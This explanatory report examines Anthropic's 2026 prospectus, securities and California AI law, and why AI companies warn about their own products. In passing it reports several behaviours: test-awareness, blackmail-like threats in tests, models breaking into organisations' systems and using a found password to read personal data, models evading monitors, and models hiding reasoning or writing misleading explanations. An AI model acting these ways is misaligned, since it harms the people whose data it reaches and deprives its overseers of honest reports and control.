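A company that makes a false statement in its prospectus may have to compensate the people who bought its shares, a heavier penalty than the loss of credibility an executive faces for getting a forecast wrong in an essay. Huxiu's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026 and that its shares began trading on 19 November. The Week's *Anthropic* puts the amount raised at $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering. If liability changes how a company describes its models, the prospectus should differ from Anthropic's launch posts and system cards, although some differences would arise anyway because investors and customers want different information.

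### Why a prospectus lists so many risks

A risk factor is a warning in a prospectus about something that could make the shares lose value. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky. A factor is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC's Regulation S-K discourages generic warnings and calls for a short summary if the list exceeds 15 pages. Anthropic's list takes up 93 of its filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

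Lawyers have good reasons to list too many risks in a prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus misstates a material fact or omits one they needed to avoid being misled, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Omitting a risk can therefore be far more expensive than adding a few lines about an unnecessary one. Specific warnings also help a company defend its forecasts in court, which matters in an initial public offering because the main statutory protection for forecasts doesn't apply.

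Jay Ritter, a scholar of share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But the risk section from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, is 50,400 words long.

Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Mills says no other company in modern history had done before. Even so, the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Suppose there was a 95% chance that lawyers would include it if the leaders believed it, and an 80% chance if they didn't (both figures are invented). A reader who started at 50% should then move only to about 54%.

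Anthropic also had less choice than most companies about whether to list human extinction as a risk. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. If the company had left out a danger that its own chief executive discusses, investors could have called the omission misleading. Amodei's earlier statements are better evidence of his beliefs than the filing is, because securities law did not require him to make them.

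Some readers thought the warning was too mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger to sound like a normal company. A sentence quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) fits this description. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI "could" pose such risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly". That is extreme for a prospectus, but milder than Amodei's estimate.

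The SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the one it filed. SEC staff may, however, ask a company to support its claims or expand its discussion of risks, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic added text on AI safety a week after the public filing. Anthropic may have done so in response to SEC questions or on its own initiative.

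### What Anthropic claimed its models can do

Anthropic made ambitious claims about Claude and AI despite the risk of liability. The company credited Claude with "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It also argued that AI could change the world economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did, and could help cure diseases such as cancer.

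Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic in effect put the size of its market at $40 trillion, the company's estimate of the economic value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. That figure does not measure how much of the work Claude could do.

Most of these claims would be hard to challenge in court. For example, nobody can yet show that AI won't cure cancer. A critic could test the adoption claim, because it is about the past, but would first have to settle what counts as adoption. Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4 was easier to check because it gave a score on a named coding test.

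The prospectus is more useful where Anthropic treated an ability as a risk. In its June essay on self-improvement, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, which sounds like an achievement. In the prospectus, as Nolan quotes it, the company warned that because its models write so much code and do some of its safety research, misaligned behaviour could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". The warning gives investors a reason to ask who checks the code, which the 80% figure alone might not.

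### What Anthropic admitted could go wrong

Anthropic described one technical problem more bluntly to investors than it had in its safety reports. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, showed signs of knowing that it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic saw this as an "urgent sign" that its tests needed to be more realistic, but still judged the model to be safe. In the system card, quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, the company expected refusals based on such suspicions to be "rare in deployment".

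A year later, Anthropic told investors that models' awareness of its tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The wording may be stronger than in 2025 because of legal liability, or because models had become more capable. A buyer who read only the 2025 description could have thought the problem was a defect in the tests that Anthropic would soon fix.

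Press accounts disagree about how Anthropic described blackmail by AI models. Mills reports that Anthropic warned that AI models, including its own, have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* says the concern is about future systems and that Anthropic does not allege that Claude behaves this way now. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic meant past tests in one passage and future products in another.

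Under securities law, a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had warned investors someone might misuse its users' data when it knew a developer already had. If Anthropic had warned only about future models, shareholders could have cited the blackmail threats Claude Opus 4 made in the company's 2025 tests, though Anthropic could have replied that those tests were artificial.

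Anthropic was less self-critical in its account of the year's security incidents. It disclosed that four models had entered real organisations' systems, and that one had used a password it found to gain administrator access and read someone's personal information. According to Mills, it also said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. This account was selective in Anthropic's favour, since the company had already called Claude Mythos 5 reckless in September.

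Anthropic was also more specific outside the prospectus about how much it devotes to safety. According to Hindustan Times, the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure. Earlier in October, Anthropic had volunteered that safety work received about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July.

### Which present harms Anthropic named

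Anthropic's Opus 4 launch post was about coding, and its system card drew attention mostly for behaviour in artificial tests. The prospectus covers more of the harms a chatbot could cause today. According to IBTimes UK, these include suicide, self-harm and violence, as well as risks to children who get around the minimum age of 18 and may be especially vulnerable to manipulation or over-reliance. Other press accounts mention misinformation and copyright disputes.

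As in existing lawsuits against technology companies, an identifiable person could claim compensation for these harms. Anthropic warned that customers might sue over damage caused by an AI agent even if those customers had set up or supervised the agent themselves. It added that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. De and colleagues found companies' safety documents vague about who would face consequences for harm. A company has to address that question in its prospectus because shareholders would bear some of the cost.

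Securities law deals with harm to investors, which isn't the same as harm to the public. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that inadequate safeguards could lead to incidents, regulation or reputational damage, which "could adversely affect our business". In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (*Fortune*, 2026), Chakravorti objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

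thezvi jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Damages under section 11 depend on how far the shares fall, so the law deters misleading statements about a scandal or an expensive accident much better than misleading statements about human extinction.

### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

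SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
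- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. It also excludes manipulation, which is on the EU's list, unless the manipulation leads to one of the incidents above. If a chatbot contributed to 5,000 separate suicides, a false statement about that danger would probably fall outside SB 53 because the deaths did not result from a single incident.

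As written, the rule would cover both a company that hid a danger and one that invented a danger to impress people. But it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic later withdrew much of its July explanation of its security incidents. Even if a court thought that explanation concerned catastrophic risk, the company could argue that it had reported its honest view after a short investigation. The exemption is sensible because a company that feared a penalty for every early mistake would publish less, and later.

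Only California's attorney general can enforce the rule, and the maximum fine is $1 million. Rijo puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity would probably deter the company more than the fine.

### Cases about exaggerated AI

US regulators have mostly acted against companies for overstating what their AI can do. In 2024 the SEC fined Delphia, an investment adviser, $225,000 for claiming to use machine learning on clients' data when it could not do so. Delphia settled without admitting or denying the findings.

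The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, finalized an order against Workado in August 2025. Workado sold a program for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC cited tests in which the program was right only 53% of the time on general text, and alleged that Workado had trained it for academic writing. Under the order, the company may not make accuracy claims without reliable evidence. Workado agreed to the order, so no judge ruled on the facts, and it paid no fine.

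This case resembles the disputes over benchmark scores, because a figure that may be accurate for one kind of material was used to describe the whole product. OpenAI's description of Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" would be harder to challenge, because courts usually treat vague boasts as puffery, meaning praise that no sensible buyer would rely on. Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 is specific, but it is true under the stated conditions. A regulator would have a better argument against OpenAI's comparison of that score with the older model's 7.8%, because the older model was tested with a different harness.

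On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation does not establish that any of them broke the law. Axios described the investigation as being about AI safety, so it could show whether the FTC will act against companies that understate their models' dangers as well as those that overstate their abilities. The FTC's policy on deception already covers omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices.

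| Rule | Overstated ability | Understated danger | Overstated danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11, on prospectuses | Yes, if specific and material | Yes, if it matters to investors | Rarely: a buyer who feared too much probably paid too little |
| FTC rules on deception | Yes | Yes, if it affects consumers' choices | Only if it helps to sell something |
| SB 53 | Only if it concerns catastrophic risk | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Yes, for catastrophic risk, unless reasonable and in good faith |

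The law covers both overstated ability and understated danger, but regulators have more experience with overstated ability, which is also easier to prove. The FTC could test Workado's detector on ordinary text. But to show that a company understated a one-in-a-thousand danger, a regulator would need evidence of what its staff knew. Overstated danger is the least likely of the three to lead to a case, unless the warning also advertises the model's power.

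### What the law leaves to the companies

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this balance, so someone harmed by Claude would have to bring a different kind of case.

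Securities law can also make a company say less. When the Los Angeles Times asked Anthropic about its prospectus, the company declined to comment, citing "quiet period" rules, which limit what companies can say during a share offering. Outsiders therefore had trouble getting answers at the time the company published its longest list of risks.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its launch posts and system cards also carry more legal risk. Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud, investors can sue over misleading public statements outside a prospectus if they can prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Researchers could compare system cards from before and after 19 November 2026. If liability makes Anthropic more careful, the later cards should contain fewer unqualified claims about what its models can do. They might also contain fewer embarrassing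 test results, like the one on blackmail, because a shareholder's lawyer could quote them.

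## Why companies warn about their own products, and what the warnings do to audiences

Securities law gave Anthropic strong reasons to list dangers in its prospectus, but companies also warn about their products when nothing requires them to. In the week OpenAI released Astra, Altman said that models were becoming "superhuman" in some capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Few other industries describe their products this way. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that tobacco and energy companies typically played down their risks.

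Some critics see the warnings as advertising and others see them as lobbying, while the companies say the warnings are sincere. A company can have all of these motives at once, but each explanation leads to predictions that the others don't.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Warnings sell | Companies publicise dangers that make a model look powerful, say less about faults, and soften the message when it puts people off |
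| Warnings win favourable rules | Companies warn officials about rivals' products and support rules that burden rivals more than themselves |
| Warnings are sincere | Staff voice the same fears in private, and the company gives up money to reduce the danger |

### Danger as a selling point

Parmy Olson argues in The Straits Times that fear is "the ultimate sales pitch". She cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that arguments are more persuasive when the speaker admits their weaknesses, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. She thinks Altman has long understood this. In his twenties, he told a Wall Street Journal reporter all about the privacy risks of his first start-up's main product. Olson concedes that, without access to Mythos, she found it hard to judge how far Anthropic was exaggerating.

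A warning can also advertise a product's power. A model that can break into a bank's computers must be good at understanding software, and the bank may want that skill for itself. Tobacco companies couldn't advertise this way, because causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette better.

Critics can unintentionally advertise a technology by warning about it. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and presents them as threats instead of promises. He was describing critics, but AI companies now often make both the promises and the warnings about their own products.

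*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) is the most detailed study of the pattern. Bareis examined the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent figures in technology, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He found four recurring themes: chatbots as sources of knowledge, chatbots as uncanny and frightening, a battle between tech giants, and a future of either apocalypse or salvation. Elon Musk combined praise and alarm in one post soon after ChatGPT's launch, calling it "scary good" and saying that "dangerously strong AI" was not far off.

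Bareis argues that people who hype a technology are mostly indifferent to whether their claims are true, but published statements can't show whether a speaker is indifferent. His list also includes the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were not selling a chatbot, but nobody from Anthropic. He found that the New York Times used the battle theme more than the chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. Journalists therefore produced some of the hype that critics blame on companies.

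Bareis recommends ignoring people who hype AI, since even criticism gives them attention. But if one of their warnings is true, ignoring it could be a serious mistake.

If warnings are advertising, companies should emphasize dangers that make a model look capable over faults that make it look unreliable. OpenAI's safety framework fits this prediction, since it tracks hacking and biological weapons but not emotional dependence. But a company worried mainly about mass deaths would make the same choice. Other disclosures don't fit the prediction. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as reckless, and OpenAI admitted that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, neither of which would reassure a business looking for software to handle its payments.

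Olson thinks that companies frighten people to impress them. Gary Marcus suspects a different commercial motive, which is to calm people who are already frightened by promising restraint. He told Daily Sabah that both companies' talk of slowing down sounded like "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash". Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous.

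A company might plausibly make alarming statements about risk to boast about its products, and reassuring ones as public relations. But using both motives to explain the statements as advertising makes that explanation very hard to test, because nothing the company could say about risk would be evidence against it.

### Rules that burden competitors

David Sacks, who was the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would sideline its competitors. Yann LeCun has made similar arguments.

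Regulation can favour large companies because many compliance costs are fixed. If testing and paperwork cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. A company with annual revenue of $100 million would spend half.

The best evidence for this explanation concerns open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two rivals have both been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Neither company releases its leading models this way, so both stand to gain if regulators examine open ones more closely. The warning may still be correct, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and users can remove its protections.

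California's SB 1047 is evidence against the lobbying explanation. This 2024 bill would have required safety tests and made developers liable for certain catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety, which warns about human extinction, helped draft it. If large AI companies had warned of catastrophe to get such rules, they should have welcomed the bill, but Bareis reports that big technology companies lobbied against it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI opposed the bill. After legislators amended it, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

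Amodei's proposals of November 2026 don't look designed to protect Anthropic, which weakens a reply Sacks could make, that companies want only rules they have helped to write. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further. A company that wanted convenient rules would normally ask Congress to override state laws. The waiting period he proposed would also slow the companies with the most powerful models, including his own, and give others time to catch up.

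### What staff say in private

Employees' private fears suggest that the warnings are not only a way to win customers or favourable laws. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

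According to these sources, the models had become difficult and sometimes impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Several employees said executives didn't understand how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

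A marketing department would want customers to think that a model is powerful and that the company developing it is responsible. These employees agreed that the models were powerful but doubted that the companies were responsible. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

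Employees had also complained long before either company prepared to sell shares. In June 2024, a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024) reports that some current staff endorsed the group's open letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. The group also said OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI would not need such agreements if it welcomed every alarming story about itself. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that more staff left or went public with their concerns in February 2026.

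But Mills gives no names and doesn't report how many employees disagreed. The two companies employ thousands of people, and those who are frightened have more reason to talk to a reporter. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to apply for these jobs, so employees could share that belief even if it were wrong. Not all employees share the fear. Lotz mentions earlier reporting by Mills that some at Anthropic expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems safely, an idea Amodei has rejected.

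Employees' sincerity doesn't prove that their executives are sincere, but there is some separate evidence that Amodei is. He writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he had his own company to promote. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in March 2026, before Mythos was publicly announced, Anthropic privately told senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. A private warning is poor advertising, although lobbyists also approach officials privately.

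### How much restraint costs

Companies can show that their warnings are sincere by giving up money. Bareis notes that no company paused its work when executives and scientists signed public letters about the dangers of AI in 2023. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed training and held back models.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If Anthropic had wanted only to sell the model, it could have done so earlier.

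Holding the model back may be a smaller sacrifice than it looks, though. *AI #162: Visions of Mythos* quotes Anthropic's admission that the model was very expensive to run and would be very expensive for customers to use. The company was trying to make it more efficient before any general release, so it might have waited even if the model had been harmless.

A company can also benefit from a model it doesn't sell. In August, Anthropic described a stronger model, called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, work with agents and generating data. The cost of withholding a model is the profit the company would have made from customers, minus the value of whatever it did instead with the model and the computing power. Outsiders don't know either figure.

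Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch. If slowing down also saves money, a company may slow down for ordinary business reasons.

Share prices don't settle the question. When Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would delay training its next model, the company's shares closed 15.9% higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that six days earlier, the day Mills published her report, the shares had fallen below their original sale price for the first time in premarket trading.

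Two days of trading can't establish that investors like a chief executive who promises to be careful and dislike employees who say the product is out of control, especially when one of those days involved forced buying. Such a reaction would make sense, but to test for it, researchers would need to compare many announcements and remove the effects of other news.

### When the warnings became unpopular

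By April 2026, alarming talk about AI had become harmful to the companies. An NBC News poll found that 26% of US voters viewed the technology positively and 46% negatively. That month, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home, and authorities found a manifesto warning of human extinction by AI.

Soon afterwards, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the public conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Lehane wanted the industry to explain why AI would be good for people and their families. He criticised both people who promised a life of leisure and "doomers" with a dark view of humanity.

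Lehane's appeal fits the explanation that companies use fear as advertising, since a company doing so would soften its message once fear started to drive people away. But someone with sincere fears might also ask for calmer language after an attack on a colleague's home. Lehane also objected to extreme predictions that had not come true, and Angelo's examples of alarming job forecasts came from executives at other companies.

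OpenAI's later actions are better evidence, because the company kept warning people even after its own policy chief had noticed the damage. In August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and in November Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These warnings count against the simplest version of the advertising explanation, although Marcus could still say that promises of restraint are meant to address the backlash.

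The evidence suggests that companies warn about their products for more than one reason. Staff fears and delayed releases are hard to explain as salesmanship alone, while the campaign against open-weight models clearly serves the interests of the companies running it. But a self-serving warning can still be true, and people who distrust the company can ask someone else to test its claims.

METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed help from AI was a large part of the reason. This supports Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up AI development, whatever his reasons for making it.

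### Do people forget about present harms?

Some critics object even to sincere warnings about extinction. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, argues that the real danger is already here, in lost jobs, more surveillance and concentrated power. If such warnings make the public forget these harms, they could do just as much damage whether or not they are sincere.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits.

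Participants were much more worried about present harms than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks.

The experiments can't show how such warnings affect funding or laws. A survey respondent can express strong concern about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a foundation with $10 million to spend has to choose, and so does a legislature with time for one AI bill. The participants also read only a few headlines, whereas politicians hear such warnings from company executives for years.

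### An evening at Harvard

A longer event can change people's estimates of the danger, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. He spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions.

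Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people, about half the audience. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The rise in the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

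| Knowledge of the subject beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their minds most. They may have heard good arguments for the first time, or they may have been less able to spot bad ones. Two experts lowered their estimates, but that is too few to show which explanation is right.

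People who chose to attend a talk with that title were not typical. Before the talk, their median answer was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although that question did not ask researchers to assume that companies would go unimpeded. There was no comparison group, and participants answered again right after the talk, when some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares also had an interest in the result as the speaker and a co-author.

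The survey had no questions about present harms, so it provides no evidence on whether warnings distract people from them. It also can't show how people react to a warning from a company. Soares was telling people not to build superintelligence, while a company usually warns of a danger and then explains why it should be the one to build the product.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

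Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the distraction argument, which they set out in two premises. The first is that talk about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to focus discussion on future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI. The second is that, if talk about existential risk has these effects, it distracts from real harms today.

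Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The timing supports them, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the best-known letters about existential risk followed in March and May 2023. Bareis believes talk of apocalypse fed the hype, but acknowledges that he did not analyse investment figures.

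**Executives in policy debates.** Executives signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but so did many academics and others without products to sell. Swoboda and colleagues argue that executives are prominent in these debates because they are rich and powerful, and would be prominent anyway. That is probably right, though a list of signatures can't show whom politicians listened to. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in a major speech in September 2023.

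Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies consistently direct attention to the future. Their main example is Google, whose chief executive in 2024 called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures made by its Gemini model "unacceptable". One response to a scandal is weak evidence of what a company normally talks about, and OpenAI and Anthropic have written a great deal about future systems. Swoboda and colleagues argue more convincingly that companies would take a risk by using talk of extinction as a distraction, because frightened voters may demand stricter rules for today's products too.

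California provides the best evidence of how politicians treat future AI risks. In 2024, Governor Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. But in 2025 the legislature passed both SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk, and SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a plan for responding to users with suicidal thoughts. Newsom signed them within weeks of each other.

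The second premise depends on whether giving attention and money to one kind of harm leaves less for another. Swoboda and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, as concern about extinction rose, AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding and public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

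Money can be diverted from research on present harms even when total funding grows. Suppose funding for research on AI's harms rises from $100 million to $300 million, while the share for present harms falls from 80% to 40% (all invented figures). Research on present harms then receives $120 million instead of $80 million. If the new donors gave only because they feared extinction, research on present harms lost nothing. If they would have given the same money anyway and kept the old division, research on present harms would have received $240 million, so it lost $120 million.

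Swoboda and colleagues also make the argument easier to defeat than it needs to be. Their version requires all four effects to occur, but a critic could drop three of them and argue only that politicians write too many bills about future AI. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter and campaigns on existential risk. The group is therefore not neutral, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

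Their paper shows only that critics have not proved that talk of extinction has diverted money or legislation from other harms, so some diversion may still have occurred. To find out, researchers could classify grants, research papers and bills by the harm they address. They could then compare places or years with more and less talk of extinction, while accounting for events such as the launch of ChatGPT.

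Politicians' responses to the warnings are ambiguous. After Mills published her report, Representative Greg Casar called on Democrats to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority and said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Investigators with the power to question staff about uncontrollable models could also ask about chatbots and suicidal users, but only if lawmakers make the inquiry broad enough.
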